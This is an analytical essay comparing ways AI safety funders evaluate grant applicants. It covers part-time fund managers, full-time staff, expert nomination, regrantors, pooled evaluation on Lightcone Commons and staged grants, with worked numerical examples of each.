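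A funder could read Redwood's changes of direction as poor planning or as a willingness to abandon ideas that don't work. The dismissals could mean that Redwood hired badly, or that it used a power funds lack to correct its mistakes. Knowledgeable people also disagreed about Redwood. Prominent figures in the field had strongly endorsed it when it started, and the defender of small research groups in the debate above counted it among the places doing the best work.

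Omega said that the Redwood post took at least 50 hours. Some of that time went to writing, which a funder could skip, but the critics already knew the field. The 40 hours assumed in the example are therefore fairly modest for a serious assessment of an organization. Even after 50 hours of work, the post had problems that commenters pointed out, and the critics acknowledged that outside readers would have caught some of them.

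The second *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* post was about Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021 that had raised $10 million from venture capitalists. The critics sent Conjecture a draft beforehand and published its response. They thought its research was low quality, but Conjecture withheld some work under its policy on information that could be dangerous if it spread, so outsiders could not tell how good that work was.

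In a later reply, Omega explained that part of its scepticism came from the limited research records of Conjecture's staff and leaders. Judging the organization therefore meant judging its management and plans and also its people, much as a fund judges individual applicants.

Several readers were not persuaded by the criticism. One appreciated both posts and the critics' good faith, but found the evidence about Conjecture often vague or a matter of opinion, and noted that anonymous writers can't back a claim with their reputation. Where the critics relied on confidential sources and Conjecture disagreed, readers had to choose which account to believe. Another reader thought research quality was the wrong test of whether Conjecture's leader was qualified to advise governments, because advising depends more on a broad understanding of AI and of other experts' opinions.

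*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response to the series, invokes the right to face one's accuser. It argues that letting anonymous critics call on an organization to stop hiring and raising money until it has answered them invites abuse. Anonymity may still be the only way to hear from people whose careers depend on the organizations they criticize. A funder can avoid part of this problem by keeping its sources confidential and checking what they say, but that takes more time.

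Reviewers who mainly assess organizations also report running out of time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, uses part-time evaluators called recommenders. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, although he worked well beyond the required hours, and that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

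A year later, *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) described a round with more than 200 applications left after a first screening. Recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz sometimes spent several times that and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Several people read each application, so each received more than nine minutes in total, but still far less than the 40 hours in the example. Dealing with organizations alone therefore doesn't solve a fund's time problem.

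### The case for backing people directly

Mowshowitz also made a case for giving money to individuals, and advised donors to look for people whose work they know personally. A donor who knows that other funders have never heard of a project has a good explanation for why it lacks money. This avoids adverse selection, because the donor has information that other funders don't.

One participant in the debate about funding individuals had given a few thousand dollars each to friends who were short of money and doing important work. The donor said that a strong majority later won large grants or contracts from respected organizations. This is the donor's own account of friends they chose. It includes no numbers, and the friends might have succeeded anyway. But it is an example of someone using knowledge that no application form would have collected.

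Donors can't use personal knowledge to judge strangers, a problem the Long-Term Future Fund faced with hundreds of applicants. Relying on it also favours people with well-off friends. Some participants feared that gifts would strain friendships, and participants disagreed about how hard people are to judge. One thought an hour was usually enough to judge a person's promise, while another thought picking exceptional individuals was far more error-prone than finding an acceptable organization. Research on interviews supports the second view unless the donor has seen the person's work.

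Funding individuals also avoids some costs. An organization has to register, keep accounts, keep raising money and usually rent an office. Once it has staff and a lease, its leaders have a reason to continue even if the original idea has failed. An individual whose project fails can stop and return the money. But an individual who depends on grant renewals for income has a reason to describe a failing project optimistically.

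Mowshowitz thought that this need to keep justifying oneself does serious damage, because people choose work that will look good at the next application. He recommended unconditional grants to people who have already shown what they can do. He had benefited from this arrangement himself, since anonymous donors paid for his writing without conditions. The Howard Hughes study supports his recommendation only for scientists with outstanding records.

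One commenter suggested asking whether one person can do the work and whether someone else could replace that person. If a project depends on one researcher's unusual idea, an organization around it adds costs but does little to protect the project if the researcher leaves. If the project is a training course that should run every year, an organization can find another teacher when the first one leaves.

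### Fellowships and host institutions

A funder can also combine direct grants with some of what organizations provide. A mentored fellowship admits people for a few months and pairs each with an experienced researcher, who supervises them and learns how good they are before anyone commits to a longer grant or job. MATS works this way, and the surprises reported from it suggest that the organizers learned things from watching people work that the selection process had missed.

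We can estimate the value of such a trial using the invented review from earlier, in which 63% of the chosen applicants are good. Twenty grants of $50,000, each lasting six months, would pay for 120 months of work, about 76 by good researchers and 44 by weak ones. The funder could instead support 20 people for three months at $30,000 each, including $5,000 for mentoring, and use the remaining $400,000 to fund eight of them for another six months. If mentors would recommend 80% of the good fellows and 10% of the others, more than 90% of the eight chosen from those recommended would be good. In total, the funder would pay for about 83 months of work by good researchers and 25 by weak ones.

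The gain is therefore modest, although it already accounts for the mentors' pay. If the mentors judged no more accurately than the original review but made independent errors, good researchers would still get about 80 months. The calculation leaves out any improvement in the fellows' work, which might well be the larger benefit. It also leaves out the mentors' time, which is scarce for the same reason that organizations grow slowly.

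A fund without a fellowship could get some of this benefit by paying half of each grant and reviewing the results before paying the rest, though someone would still have to do the reviewing.

A fellowship's selection rate and its alumni's later jobs can make it look more effective than it is. A programme that admits 5% of its applicants will mostly have capable alumni even if it teaches them nothing. If 70 of 100 fellows find research jobs but 60 would have done so anyway, the programme helped ten of them find jobs. Employers may still gain from a high placement rate, because the fellowship has done part of their selection for them. To find out whether it also made fellows better researchers, the programme would need to follow up the applicants it narrowly rejected, as a fund would.

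Some institutions host people who bring their own funding. Universities have long hosted scientists with outside grants, including the Howard Hughes investigators. In AI safety, the Centre for Enabling Effective Altruism Learning & Research gives people a place to live and work while they study or do research. A host that is a registered charity can also receive a grant and handle the payments, if it is willing to take on the legal work.

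How much a host organization helps with selection depends on whether the host or the funder chooses first. If the funder picks someone and then finds them a place to work, the applicant pool is unchanged, though colleagues may notice if the person stops working. If the host accepts people only after its own researchers have read their work, the funder gets a second opinion from people who will share an office with the grantee. Hubinger's weekly conversations with Shimi provided some supervision and took about 50 hours of a senior researcher's time a year.

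## What funders have tried in place of part-time review

Several funders have tried to evaluate AI safety researchers without relying on people who review applications in their spare time. Most of these arrangements are new, and the people who run them have published much more about their design than about their results.

### Full-time staff

The Transformative AI Fund kept the Long-Term Future Fund's open applications but replaced its part-time managers with employees. Lundin runs it full-time. When EA Funds announced the fund in August 2026, it was also hiring a programme officer to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. Grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000.

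The new fund's two employees are only slightly more staff than the old fund's estimated 1.5 full-time equivalents. If both spend 80% of a 2,000-hour year on applications, and as many people apply as in the year to March 2023, each application will get 3.6 hours, compared with an estimated 3.4 at the old fund. The new fund gains mainly because its staff work regular hours. Lundin can expect a colleague to work through the queue every week, which Bergal could not expect of volunteers.

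At first, the fund may run out of money before it runs out of staff time. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for 25 grants at the old average of $40,000, and two employees could spend more than 100 hours on each. EA Funds was trying to raise much more and thought the field could use several times as much.

The new fund also has a somewhat different purpose. EA Funds argued that the field has plenty of courses and fellowships for developing people but few ways to start organizations, and that reliable small grants would persuade more people to try. Individuals can still apply, but the fund will judge many of them as founders. A proposal for six months of independent research fits this purpose less clearly than it fitted the old fund's.

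EA Funds would not promise response times until it was sure it could meet them, and it asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. It promised the first report before the end of 2026, and none appears to have come out by the start of December. Its main precedent was its own Animal Welfare Fund, which it said succeeded because of a full-time head and the team she hired. That success included raising a lot of money, which is weak evidence that full-time staff choose better grants.

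Employees can also spend a long time on small grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund in its early years, used its own staff to run an older scheme called EA Grants. They spent about 740 hours distributing £500,000 and expected to spend another 100, mostly on finding mentors for grantees and complying with financial rules. That works out to about £600 distributed per hour, compared with the Centre's estimate of £20,000 for Open Philanthropy. The Centre thought the comparison had limitations, and some of the hours went to supervision that the Long-Term Future Fund seldom provided.

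#### Whether full-time grantmakers lose touch

Parikh's doubt that full-time grantmakers would have equally deep views is plausible. A researcher who becomes a grantmaker knows the field as it was when they left. After two years of reading proposals, they may need someone else to tell them which problems are still open.

But they also learn things that a researcher doesn't. EA Funds argued that reading thousands of applications and following the results gives a better overview of the field and its people than most individuals have. That overview helps a grantmaker recognize the tenth proposal for the same training course, but is much less help in finding a mistake in a mathematical argument. Losing touch should therefore do the most damage when a fund judges technical research and the least when it judges founders, whom the new fund favours. Parikh will advise the fund, so its staff can still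 draw on some of the old managers' knowledge.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also worried about professional funders because he expected many new donors to give to cautious, bureaucratic ones that fear negative selection and tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Such a funder might keep regular hours and good records but still refuse anyone unusual.

### Nomination by trusted experts

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, also funds outside researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It explained in *Grantmaking* that its "limited evaluation capacity" meant it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record.

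Nomination reduces reading because the experts have already done a first sort. Suppose 60% of nominees have projects worth funding, compared with 30% of open applicants. Suppose also that the funder uses the hypothetical review from earlier, which passes 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. From 100 nominees, the funder would make 48 good grants and 8 bad ones. To make 48 good grants from open applications, it would have to read 200 of them, and it would also make 28 bad grants.

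Nomination also offers some protection against adverse selection. Someone whom five funders have rejected can't simply send a sixth application, because an expert has to nominate them. The nominee may not have been looking for money.

Nomination excludes people the nominators don't know. FAR.AI means to support independent researchers as well as academics, but all four grants it lists went to people at universities, three in the US and one in Switzerland. Four grants are too few to demonstrate a bias, but experts who are asked for names will probably think first of people whose papers they have read. That puts an engineer who left a software job six months ago and hasn't written any papers at a disadvantage. FAR.AI planned to open public calls for proposals, so it seems to have regarded nomination as temporary. Its list describes each project's aims but gives no results.

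### Regrantors

A regrantor has a budget and chooses what to examine. A regrantor with $50,000 to give through Manifund can fund a researcher they met at a workshop without first reading a queue of applications or answering everyone who asks. This avoids a backlog and uses the regrantor's personal knowledge. But if no regrantor notices an applicant, their application may go unread.

Giving individuals this much discretion can also distort their friendships. The fund financed by FTX's founders kept its regrantors' identities private to avoid such effects, while Manifund names its regrantors. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, had heard that regranting led groups of friends to perform for the people with money, and at least one story of a regrantor choosing grantees they found attractive. Chen respected the reasons for secrecy but thought it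 "maybe didn't really work".

These stories are second-hand, but secrecy does make favouritism harder to catch, because outsiders can't notice a conflict of interest if they don't know who made the grant. Publishing the names has a drawback too, since it tells applicants rejected by another funder whom to approach next. Young wanted stronger reporting of conflicts, and suggested prediction markets on whether Lightcone Commons evaluators would fail to declare an important one. Alexander is more conservative, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists complicated conflicts of interest among the reasons good ideas went unfunded.

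Chen thought the biggest errors in FTX's regranting were "errors of omission not commission", meaning grants that nobody made. Omissions are hard to document, and Chen has a stake in the question because he helped to build Manifund's programme. If he is right, stricter checks on regrantors would have addressed the smaller problem.

### Pooled evaluation on Lightcone Commons

Habryka's team opened Lightcone Commons to applications in the summer of 2026. It is a platform on which several funders consider the same applications and share the cost of the projects they agree on. A round works as follows:

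1. Applicants answer four questions, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and practical details. Staff read each application and rate it from one to five stars.
2. Each evaluator ranks projects by marginal value, which means the good that the next dollar would do. An evaluator might want to give project A money until another dollar there does no more good than a first dollar for project B, and then fund both.
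3. Each funder makes a similar ranking, but can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder who trusts one evaluator most can follow that person's choices up to some amount and then start following somebody else's too.
4. The software combines the rankings. Funders who support the same project, or follow the same evaluator, split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.
5. Funders look at the result and may change their budgets or rankings, after which the others can respond. The round ends when everybody approves. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months may not take part again.

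Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and would pay up to $100,000 towards a project. Another is giving away $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Without such a rule, the smaller funder could have saved $25,000 by waiting for the larger one to pay $100,000. The larger funder would have had just as much reason to wait, and the project would have received nothing while both waited. Mowshowitz, who was an evaluator in the first round, thought participants could game the rule a little, but not without making it obvious.

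#### Reviewing time and pay

A funder who already trusts an evaluator may need only two or three hours for a round. Habryka recommended about 10 hours for a funder who must choose whom to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to judge projects directly. The platform therefore lets a donor vet an evaluator instead of an individual or organization.

Lightcone Commons evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. The launch post named seven evaluators for the first round, including Habryka, Parikh and Mowshowitz, so the seven would have spent at least 420 to 560 hours in total. At the Long-Term Future Fund's estimated 2.3 hours per application, that is enough time for roughly 180 to 240 applications, while Lightcone Commons hopes to attract thousands.

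Lightcone Commons does not require evaluators to read every application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected each recommender to at least skim every application in the round, and assigned each one to somebody for a closer look. It also normally required a project to win a small "speculation grant" first, although recommenders could make exceptions. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore whole subjects, and Mowshowitz planned to skip anything outside his core interests. That saves him time, but a project outside everyone's interests may be read only by the staff. One reader asked whether the staff would end up steering money by their own criteria.

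Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. If seven evaluators split the 2% fee on $20 million equally, each would get about $57,000, or $710 to $950 an hour if they worked the minimum hours. The true rate will be lower, because large funders pay reduced fees, some money bypasses the evaluators, and many evaluators will work longer than the minimum. It could still be well above the $60 to $120 an hour that the Long-Term Future Fund offered to pay a chair. The arrangement partly tests a critic's 2019 suggestion that good evaluators were scarce because the job paid too little. But the fee depends on how much money evaluators attract, whether or not their grants turn out well.

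#### One supporter is enough

Nobody on Lightcone Commons can veto a grant, so a project needs only one evaluator with enough money behind them. This suits unusual ideas, like the Long-Term Future Fund's voting rule, but it also gives weak applicants several chances, as with Broecker's banks. If five evaluators each read every application and made independent errors at the same rate as the invented review, 67% of bad applicants would win over at least one.

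In practice, the figure for grants should be much lower. Evaluators must rank projects and have limited money, so a project that one of them only mildly likes may get nothing. They can also read each other's objections before the round closes. Neither safeguard stops an evaluator who is enthusiastic about a harmful project and unmoved by criticism. That risk is smallest with grants for individual research.

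The reviewers might also agree with each other more than independent reviewers would. In one earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner of Lightcone Commons, had similar applicants and funders but different recommenders. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes about five evaluators, chosen partly for their networks. Comparing their choices with those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders would have closely resembled the NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

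#### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tentative contributions totaled about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose giving Coefficient Giving has long handled, was to add about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing, planned to contribute about $2 million.

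By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and announced a report on the round. The launch figures are plans, and it is too early to know what the grants achieved. Outsiders may also find it hard to check how much went to individuals. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders choose whether to publish their grants, and evaluators choose whether to publish their rankings.

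Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for more than 60% of the planned money, and funders can leave at any time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the industry could shrink most of the pool at once, however many funders share the platform.

Lightcone Commons accepts individuals and can arrange fiscal sponsorship for those whose work counts as charitable, in which a charity receives and administers the money for them. A separate company signs contracts with people and businesses that can't receive charitable grants. Habryka warned that he had found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. An Indian applicant suggested that the company could instead pay for research as a service, which Indian law treats differently from a foreign donation, and Habryka said he would look into it.

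#### Quick grants between rounds

A researcher who applied just after the August deadline would have waited five months, until late January 2027, for the regular decision. The Long-Term Future Fund's median wait had been 29 days. When a reader complained, Habryka said that later rounds would average about two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds, which would cut the wait to two or three weeks.

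For anything more urgent, a funder can give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately. This is regranting with a later review. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $40,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards nothing, the grantor normally doesn't get the money back, though a funder may refund part of it if the project came close to winning an award.

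Grantors whose choices evaluators endorse can therefore make more grants. If the rounds always repay 80% of what a grantor spends, and the grantor gives the refunds away again, a budget of $100,000 eventually pays for $500,000 of grants, compared with $125,000 if the rounds repay 20%. But a grantor can raise the repayment rate by guessing what evaluators already like. Someone who looks for good projects that evaluators tend to overlook will run out of money sooner, unless funders reward the results later, as Habryka encouraged them to do.

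### Checks between funders

Manifund consulted other funders on only two of about 20 grants, mostly to avoid bothering them. A fund that accepts applications continuously, makes 250 grants a year and asks four other funders about each one sends 1,000 separate enquiries. At 10 minutes each, these take 167 hours of other grantmakers' time. If the fund used quarterly rounds, it could send the same names in 16 lists, one to each funder per quarter.

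Delays also become more likely with each funder consulted. If each of four funders replies within two days 80% of the time, all four do so only 41% of the time. A fund can set a deadline and go ahead without the missing replies, but the person who didn't reply may be the one who knew about faked data.

Referring a whole application to another funder takes even more work than asking a question, and it was rare. Bergal and colleagues counted two such referrals by the Long-Term Future Fund between January 2022 and April 2023, when it paid out 327 grants. The two applications were worth $501,000 together, so each was several times the usual size.

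Grantmakers can answer some questions from public records without taking up anyone's time. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources in one database, so a grantmaker can see who has funded an applicant before. But a list of grants doesn't include refusals or grants that recipients have asked a fund to keep private.

Lightcone Commons makes some of these checks part of the review. It imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a newer application site called grantmaking.ai. In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to read earlier comments that their colleagues chose to share widely. That should make it harder for a rejected project to apply again to someone who knows nothing about it. But one evaluator's mistaken criticism could now reach all the funders, so they would be more likely to make the same errors.

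Serious accusations need a more careful process than a comment box. Chen has proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its verdicts and reasoning, so that funders and event organizers could rely on the same findings. An accused applicant could then answer the charge. Young also wanted a way to report misconduct, but did not know how to prevent a chilling effect.

### Small first grants and renewal on results

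A funder that can't judge applicants in advance can pay for a short trial and look at the work. The Long-Term Future Fund did this informally, since grantees who reapplied had results to show. Other funders plan from the start for a second stage after the trial.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, criticized one such scheme from outside AI safety. The Laude Institute, founded by the venture capitalist Andy Konwinski, runs the scheme with partial funding from the US National Science Foundation. It gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months the teams compete for a $10 million multi-year funding round. The first stage accounts for $2 million, a sixth of the total. Bak-Coleman compared the scheme to a start-up accelerator and objected that its permitted topics favour industry. The second competition could strengthen that bias, because teams that want the larger award have six months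 to adapt their work to the committee's preferences.

Each stage also takes up applicants' time. Bak-Coleman imagined a fellowship that pays one researcher for a year and attracts 300 applicants, who each spend a day on the form. Together they use more research time than the fellowship supports. With a form that takes an hour, like the Long-Term Future Fund's, 300 applicants would spend fewer than 40 working days in total.

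The European Research Council runs a second funding stage open only to its current and former grantees. The Brussels Times' *EU awards €27.3m to explore research breakthroughs’ real-world potential* (2026) reports that 182 of 554 proposals each won €150,000 to develop earlier findings. Every applicant has already passed a demanding review, so the funder can approve a third of the proposals without lowering its standards much.

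For small grants to individuals, the saving depends on what the fund learns after the first payment. Suppose a fund has $4 million and 63% of the people it chooses are good, as in the unscreened pool used earlier. It could make 100 grants of $40,000 and support 63 good people for the full period. Or it could pay everyone $10,000, review their early work, and give $30,000 more to those who look promising. If the review keeps 90% of the good grantees and half of the others, the fund can start about 123 people and support about 70 good ones for the full period. That is 11% more good people, but it requires about 123 additional reviews.

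The staged offer may also change who applies. A person with a secure job must give it up for a quarter of the money and a promise of another review, while someone with no other offer risks much less. If this lowers the share of good people among those chosen from 63% to about 55%, the whole gain disappears. A fund can reduce the risk by telling grantees early what they must show, or by paying for part-time work first so nobody has to resign.

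### Bringing the work in-house

A small funder can also stop paying outside researchers and hire staff instead. Balsa Research, a policy nonprofit that Mowshowitz founded, spent about $60,000 on two academic teams studying US shipping law. In a letter reproduced in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026), Jennifer Chen, who runs Balsa, reported that neither team had produced meaningful results, although some might still come. She wrote that economics students at leading universities had so many options that another source of money barely affected what they worked on.

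Balsa has since moved more of its research in-house and hired a full-time analyst. Jennifer Chen credits the analyst with much more research and better contacts in Washington. Two teams are very little evidence, and the subject has nothing to do with AI, but the account fits the theory that people with the best outside options are the hardest to attract with a grant. Hiring also let Balsa decide what its analyst worked on, which a grant often doesn't allow.

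### The arrangements side by side

Part-time review by the Long-Term Future Fund is the baseline for comparing them.

| Arrangement | Reviewing time | Openness to strangers | Exposure to projects refused elsewhere | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time managers (Long-Term Future Fund) | Roughly 2 to 3 hours per application, at irregular times | High, though managers favoured people they knew | High | More than 820 grants, with a follow-up of 23 |
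| Full-time staff (Transformative AI Fund) | Perhaps 3 to 4 hours per application, at regular times | High | High | Announced plans; first report promised by the end of 2026 |
| Nomination (FAR.AI) | Low for the funder, because experts do the first sort | Very low | Low | Four listed grants, without results |
| Regrantors (Manifund) | Whatever each regrantor chooses | Low for anyone they don't notice | Low if they seek people out, high if they wait for requests | Recollections and second-hand stories |
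| Pooled evaluation (Lightcone Commons) | At least 60 to 80 hours per evaluator in the first round | Anyone can apply, but evaluators can skip applications | High, though evaluators can share what they know | One completed round, too recent for outcomes |
| Checks between funders | About 10 minutes per enquiry (assumed), plus the wait | Lower if funders copy each other's doubts | Lower | Grantmakers' testimony |
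| Small first grants | A second review of every grantee | High if the first stage is open | High at first, lower at renewal | Descriptions of schemes, with no comparison against single grants |

Lightcone Commons could eventually produce better evidence than the others because its evaluators also rank projects that their money probably won't reach. Two years after a round, someone could check whether the projects an evaluator ranked highest had done best, including some that nobody funded. They could use the same records to test whether evaluators who still do research predict results better than full-time grantmakers. Funders could then choose which evaluators to follow based on past accuracy, if someone pays for the follow-up and the evaluators agree to release their rankings.
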